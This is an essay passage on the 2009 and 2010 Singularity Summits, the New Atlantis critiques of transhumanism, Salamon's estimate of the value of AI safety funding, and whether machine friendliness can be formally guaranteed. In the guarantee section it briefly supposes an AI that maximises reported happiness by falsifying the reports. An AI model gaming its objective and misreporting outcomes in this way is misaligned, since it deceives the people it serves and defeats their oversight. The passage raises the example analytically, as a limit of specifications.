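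The first objection conflates two questions. Whether an asteroid of a given size would kill everyone is a question for scientists, and a vote can't change the answer. But how much a country should spend to lower the risk depends on values, and Schulman was right that technocrats have no special authority over that. Yudkowsky's chapter is milder about people's stupidity than the talk Schulman heard. It describes mental short cuts that "quickly return good approximate answers in many cases" and go wrong in predictable ways. People think, for example, that murder kills more often than stomach cancer, and newspapers' choice of stories helps explain such errors.

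The football objection is to something Yudkowsky hadn't proposed. He asked why so little was spent on survival, and that spending could grow a hundredfold without closing any football stadiums.

The comments under the post were sharper. One reader cited the phrase "mere rationality" and told Schulman that he valued reason less than the average scientist did. This reader did not think the average person was crazy, but agreed with Yudkowsky that what counts as sane "is set by a very low bar". A commenter defending Schulman replied that philosophers had shown decades ago that the "hyper-rational project" of Yudkowsky and Salamon was impossible. The commenter did not say which philosophers or how they had shown it, so there is little to assess.

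A third comment compared Schulman to a medieval serf who blames all his troubles on God, and pointed out that a good homeowner insures his house. The insurance comparison is useful but inexact, since insurance pays the survivors and extinction leaves none. A smoke alarm would be a closer comparison, because homeowners buy one without believing that a fire is likely and then carry on as usual.

Schulman also found Yudkowsky condescending, and speakers in the next session disagreed about how to persuade people. On a panel with Yudkowsky and Thiel, Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned for research to end ageing, recommended "embarrassing people" to make them see how wrong they are. Thiel disagreed, saying that people have many cultures and value systems and may have deep-seated reasons for their beliefs, so he preferred to explain his points. Schulman had just written something similar about persuasion,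 and in The New Atlantis he judged Thiel easily the most charming man on the stage.

### Salamon's calculation

Anna Salamon was scheduled for the last 20 minutes, according to the timetable posted by Kittross (2009). Her talk included a rough calculation of the value of thinking about AI, but she spent much of it arguing that people act out of habit or to fill a role, when a few written estimates would serve their goals better. She gave the example of people who spend years in medical school for the sake of being a doctor, without comparing salaries. Schulman asked in The New Atlantis whether she spoke at conferences because that maximised her finances.

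The argument behind the numbers came from Salamon's opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*. She claimed that intelligence can transform the world, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill everyone, and that a controlled one could save everything people care about.

In the closing talk she put the risk from AI at 7 percent, which Schulman took to mean the chance of the world ending, and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion. The product is an expected loss of 490 million lives. She then divided the benefit of reducing the risk by the effort it would take. A reader commenting on a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011) quoted the result from the transcript as about 800 lives for each half day of work or each $100 of funding.

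That is eight lives per dollar. To save eight of 7 billion lives on average, a dollar has to lower the chance of extinction by a little more than one in a billion. If every dollar did as well as the first, about $61 million would eliminate the entire 7 percent risk. Salamon's estimate doesn't require this, since early money may achieve more than later money, but it depends heavily on the assumed effect of a dollar. Nobody had a record of past successes from which to estimate that effect. The assumed figure could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the true effect would be negative if the research helped someone build a dangerous machine sooner.

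Salamon warned the audience not to trust the figures too much but said the bargain seemed robust. Years later she withdrew the second statement. In comments on the 2011 appeal, Peter Wildeford wrote that he would spend his money on the Institute if the claim was true, while another reader thought a rough calculation with such a result was probably wrong.

Schulman thought the calculations were especially silly and the talk "a very underwhelming end to the summit". J. Storrs Hall, who had worked on similar decision theory in the 1990s, called the talk very nice. In Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, he agreed that people should put far more effort into AI. But he concluded from the two talks on human error that, since people decide so badly, they should build AI as fast as possible and let it do better, adding, "It's a low bar." Salamon and Yudkowsky would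 have disliked this conclusion. It leaves out Salamon's third claim, and a machine that reasons flawlessly towards the wrong goal is more dangerous than one that makes mistakes.

Hall also complained that the calculation ignored the value of the future AIs' lives to the AIs themselves. This is a serious objection if such machines could be conscious. Counting that value might make a good outcome much better, but it might also make the loss of humanity seem less bad, provided the machines that replaced people had lives worth living. Salamon's opening talk gave a reason to doubt that they would: curiosity, play and love are particular to human minds, and a machine built for other goals would probably lack them.

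### Schulman's verdict

Schulman's retrospective, quoted at length in *Singularity Summit Postscript*, was mostly about the event itself. For a movement with such revolutionary aims, he wrote, the summit was "rather conventional", a rapid succession of lectures and slides. He praised the organisers for running it smoothly, but thought they had chosen the wrong model. He considered the Singularity a movement rather than a business, an academic discipline or a science. Its followers, many of whom knew it only from the internet, had come to meet each other and talk about what they were doing. They were liveliest in the breaks, and several told him they were frustrated at not getting to ask a question.

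Schulman suggested running future summits more like seminars. The blogger who quoted him instead wanted a closing event modelled on political rallies and religious revivals, although Schulman had disliked the rally atmosphere.

When the videos appeared in November, he wrote in The New Atlantis (2009) that the three best were Chalmers on simulation, the conversation with Stephen Wolfram, and Thiel on the economy. He also recommended Brad Templeton's talk on robotic cars as one of the most entertaining and plausible. He didn't recommend either of Kurzweil's talks or any by the Institute's own researchers.

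## Michael Anissimov's replies and the San Francisco summit of 2010

### The first replies

Several bloggers who noticed Schulman's coverage in October 2009 told their readers about his stance on transhumanism. Anissimov's Accelerating Future and a blog called the Speculist described The New Atlantis as anti-transhumanist. Brian Wang, who ran the technology blog Next Big Future, found that the bias showed only occasionally, and *Singularity Summit Postscript* welcomed Schulman's view as a "useful counterpoint" to the movement's usual enthusiasm. The label was accurate for a blog founded to criticise transhumanism, but it didn't show whether Schulman was right about Chalmers or Thiel.

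Readers today know Anissimov's side mainly through quotations chosen mostly by his opponents, which probably makes him look worse than he did at the time. He wasn't always hostile. In a post that probably dates from the blog's first months, he described what he considered a serious problem in transhumanist thinking and credited Futurisms, especially an essay by Rubin, with prompting the thought. The New Atlantis was happy to "help set Mr. Anissimov on the right path", but did not explain what the problem was.

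The same notice made fun of Anissimov for finding it "unacceptable" that rifle bullets do severe damage to the human body, on the grounds that bullets are designed to hurt us. A commenter asked whether people should therefore leave diseases uncured. Most diseases aren't designed, but the commenter had a point. A bullet's purpose has no bearing on whether people would be better off surviving it, and nobody finds it odd that police officers wear armoured vests.

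Another commenter took Rubin's essay as a warning against mass movements and thought the danger remote. The commenter expected people to sort themselves into transhumanist and traditional communities, which could trade with each other, while the most radical could leave for space. Separation might settle a dispute over how long to live, but it would not help against a machine that could kill everyone. The commenter expected no such machine before the 22nd century, partly because a developer of Mathematica had once said that the software for one would take a thousand years.

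### San Francisco, August 2010

The next summit took place on 14 and 15 August 2010 at the Hyatt Regency in San Francisco. Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, announced a shift towards neuroscience, biology and what Vinge called intelligence amplification, according to the press release *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010). He called this "the other route to the Singularity". People would use technology to become more intelligent, then use that intelligence to improve the technology. This process resembles I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, with people as part of the loop, but it would probably be slower, because a brain implant needs years of trials, whereas a program can be copied in minutes.

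The speakers included Irene Pepperberg, who studied intelligence in parrots, Ellen Heber-Katz, who worked on mice that regrow tissue, and the magician and sceptic James Randi. According to the press release, the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski believed people were ten years from being able to upload themselves, but no one had been uploaded by the end of 2020.

Readers of the announcement argued about the older route. One pointed out that researchers might discover how to write a mind long after computers had become fast enough to run it. If computers double in speed every two years and the discovery comes 20 years late, the first such mind will think about a thousand times as fast as a person. Someone working on an AI project replied that neural networks were a dead end. Neural networks turned out to be the successful method, and they also weaken the first reader's argument, because their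 abilities grew along with the computing power used to train them instead of appearing 20 years after computers were fast enough.

Kurzweil spoke on how to build a mind, and estimated how complicated the brain's design can be. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 million bytes. Kurzweil thought that removing the repetition would leave 50 million bytes, and assigned half of that to the brain, equivalent to about a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers (not the Myers who reported on the New York summit for Forbes) attacked the talk for a second time in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010). He complained that Kurzweil had no reason for any date except a vague appeal to exponential growth. Kurzweil had protested that he gave two decades, not one, for understanding the brain's basic principles, but Myers did not care which it was.

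His first and deeper objection was that a genome is not a program for a brain, because a brain takes shape as proteins and cells act on one another during growth. Kurzweil's figure is still a sensible estimate of how much information the genome contributes to the design. But simulating the brain's growth would take much more information than the genome contains, just as simulating the baking of bread would take much more than the recipe, which is short because the flour and the oven supply the chemistry.

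Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the company DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman that same year, also spoke. MIRI lists Hassabis's talk as one on combining neuroscience with machine learning, a middle course between copying a brain and ignoring it. Legg's subject was universal measures of intelligence. He and Marcus Hutter had proposed one in 2007, which scores an agent by the rewards it can earn in every environment that a computer could simulate:

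score = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The score also doesn't depend on what the rewards are for, so a machine could score extremely well and be lethal, which was the Institute's worry.

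Vassar's own talk appears in the archive as *The Darwinian method*. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* quotes him as saying, more starkly, that either robots will kill you and everyone you love or you will live forever. The machines could also come too late for anyone now alive, who would then die of ordinary causes.

Yudkowsky's title, *Simplified humanism and positive futurism*, echoed a 2007 essay in which he argued that transhumanism is ordinary humanism without the exceptions. In his view, if it is good to save a child's life and to cure a 45-year-old man, anyone who thinks it stops being good at a greater age should explain why.

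No Futurisms post about the San Francisco summit has turned up. The closest thing to a reply to Yudkowsky is Schulman's account of a different conference, the H+ Summit, which the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ held at Harvard in June 2010. Schulman had covered it at length, with posts on talks including Patrick Hopkins's case that uploading will not work and David Pearce's call to abolish suffering in all sentient life (The New Atlantis, 2010). He found it worse organised than the New York summit. Most speakers had ten minutes, and the organisers skipped every scheduled question session.

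He wrote afterwards in The New Atlantis (2010) that he was struck most by how human the transhumanists were. They ate burritos together, drank beer in somebody's workshop and looked nervously for someone to talk to. He thought beings with no need to eat, travel or struggle to know another person could have none of these experiences, and he doubted that people who wanted to become such beings understood what they would get in exchange. A commenter answered that very powerful minds could still eat and talk if they enjoyed it.

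Schulman's argument is somewhat persuasive against the wish to leave all human needs behind, but much less so against Yudkowsky's essay, since a man who lives to 150 can still eat burritos. At the party, Schulman did agree with Ramez Naam, who also spoke in San Francisco, that Einstein's life would be better than a life spent eating ice cream, even if Einstein had never shared his work with anyone.

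### The malware quarrel

John Derbyshire, who attended the New York summit, had written in National Review that it was odd to listen to talk of whole brain emulation while worrying about files he might have lost to a computer virus. Schulman expanded on the joke in 2011, at Anissimov's expense.

According to a notice on Accelerating Future's feed, probably from March of that year, malware had infected the server and Anissimov was reinstalling everything. In The New Atlantis' *Transhumanist Tech Failures*, Schulman asked whether the technical term was "an infestation of unfriendly un-AI". He also cited garbled headlines from H+ Magazine and the computer trouble that had delayed talks at Harvard. When the organisers joked that Steve Jobs had recently had similar trouble, Schulman noted that Jobs was asking only that people buy his computers, "not that we literally live in them".

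Anissimov replied in the comments that he always stressed that technology fails, and that only transhumanism drew attention to the technologies whose failure could mean extinction. Another reader agreed that the infection illustrated his worries, but a third objected that engineers warn about failures all the time. His claim about transhumanism was also false, since Bill Joy, who wanted the technologies stopped, had given such a warning in 2000.

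Schulman's second post was about what he called the disinformation campaign of transhumanist "caution". He suggested in The New Atlantis that the movement's cautious wing, in which he included Yudkowsky, Bostrom and even Kurzweil, did harm by reassuring everyone else. An enthusiast who hears that the project is reckless can answer that serious people are already working on the dangers, and keep looking forward to the future with a clear conscience.

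His evidence was thin. He quoted Anissimov's new post on security, which warned that Hitler and Stalin were "goofballs and amateurs" compared with future minds, and noted that it never considered giving up the project. He also recalled that Anissimov had once written a post welcoming the idea of deliberately warming the planet, then deleted it because warming might release methane trapped in frozen deposits. Anissimov deserves credit for changing his mind when someone pointed out a danger, but he could have looked for dangers before endorsing the idea.

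Legg, who was on the San Francisco programme, would have been a better example for Schulman. In a 2011 interview with the blog Less Wrong, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, and he was building it at the time. So a person can fear a technology and still be comfortable working on it. But Schulman offered no evidence on whether the cautious writers made others less careful. A commenter asked him whether he would prefer that nobody think about the ethics at all, since the show "always, always" goes on.

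In the last exchange, that summer, Anissimov posted that his server was still infected and that he didn't "know jack about viruses". He supposed that The New Atlantis would use this as evidence that a Singularity will never happen, then added that the journal had already done so. According to Schulman, he then removed a reader's criticism of this jibe, then the jibe, and finally the whole post, without noting the changes.

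Schulman republished the deleted text with his answer, *There Is No 'Undo' Button for the Singularity*. The archive of The New Atlantis (2011) places the answer between posts dated 23 June and 4 August. Schulman was right that neither of his earlier posts had treated the malware as proof that the Singularity would never come, and he was entitled to complain about the silent edits. His remark that a spokesman for Friendly AI ought to know about computer security was fair to Anissimov but irrelevant to whether the Institute's researchers could do their work.

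### Could anyone guarantee a friendly machine?

Schulman's main argument in The New Atlantis was technical. He had studied AI, computer security and software verification at university, and wrote that anyone who understood the basics "would laugh at the notion" of highly complex software with guaranteed behaviour, especially behaviour as sophisticated as friendliness. He asked why, if such guarantees were possible, nobody could rid simple blogs of malware.

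The claim was already doubtful when stated that broadly. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of C, and the computer-checked proof had some 200,000. The proof took about 11 person-years, not counting the time spent developing tools for it. Its guarantee held as long as the hardware worked and the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, made no mistakes.

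Anissimov's server is therefore little evidence of what careful engineers can achieve, because nobody had tried to prove its software correct. It does illustrate a different difficulty, which is that people often go without such proofs. Most kept using ordinary software after seL4 appeared, since proof is expensive and ordinary software is good enough for a blog. A proof that one AI was friendly would not protect anyone from a second AI whose makers had not paid for a proof.

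Defining "friendly" is a bigger obstacle to a proof than the length of the program. A proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and the designers of seL4 could write theirs down exactly, including what should happen when a program asks for a piece of memory. Nobody has an equally exact description of what is good for people. If engineers proved that a machine would maximise reported happiness, the machine could still do so by falsifying the reports.

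Yudkowsky and his colleagues knew this, and considered the difficulty the reason for the work. They wanted something stronger than testing because a machine that redesigns itself has many chances to go wrong. If each redesign had one chance in a thousand of corrupting the machine's goals, the chance that they were still intact after 1,000 redesigns would be about 37 percent. This is a good answer to anyone who expects others to build such machines regardless, but someone who thinks people could refrain from building them will see the same calculation as a reason to stop.

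So far Schulman has been right about what engineers can guarantee in practice. Nobody has proved that a leading AI model is friendly, partly for lack of an exact specification and partly because of how the models are built. Programmers wrote seL4 line by line and could say what each line was for, whereas training sets the billions of numbers inside a neural network without a programmer choosing any of them for a purpose. Developers therefore rely mostly on tests, which can cover only a small share of the situations in which a model will be used. A guarantee may be possible, but it would require a much better understanding of trained networks or a different way of building the machine.

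### Small errors and human choices

Schulman next argued that small mistakes in a mind, a body or the biosphere can lead to catastrophe, and that nobody can reverse them as easily as they can delete a blog post. One reader thought most problems with altering the biosphere were "either imaginary or trivial", and was told that turning potatoes into unicorns must be trivial too.

Complexity alone doesn't make a system fragile. People lose brain cells throughout their lives and mostly keep functioning. The danger is greatest where an error makes itself worse and nobody can undo it, as when methane warms the planet and that releases more methane. An intelligence explosion with slightly wrong goals would be the same kind of error. Anissimov had been saying so for years, and the two men disagreed only about whether to proceed.

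The Futurisms editors disagreed about the transhumanists' forecasts. Keiper found many of the broad predictions basically implausible, while Rubin and Schulman thought many of them at least theoretically possible. All three agreed that the Singularity was not inevitable and that choosing to bring it about would be a bad idea. Schulman quoted the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience".

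Weizenbaum's warning applies well to the commenter for whom the show always goes on, but less well to the Institute, which claimed that somebody would build the machines even if most people declined. That prediction could be true even though everyone is free to refuse. If ten laboratories each have an independent 20 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 89 percent. If one laboratory refuses, the chance falls only to 87 percent. An agreement that bound all ten would lower it much further, but Schulman did not propose one.
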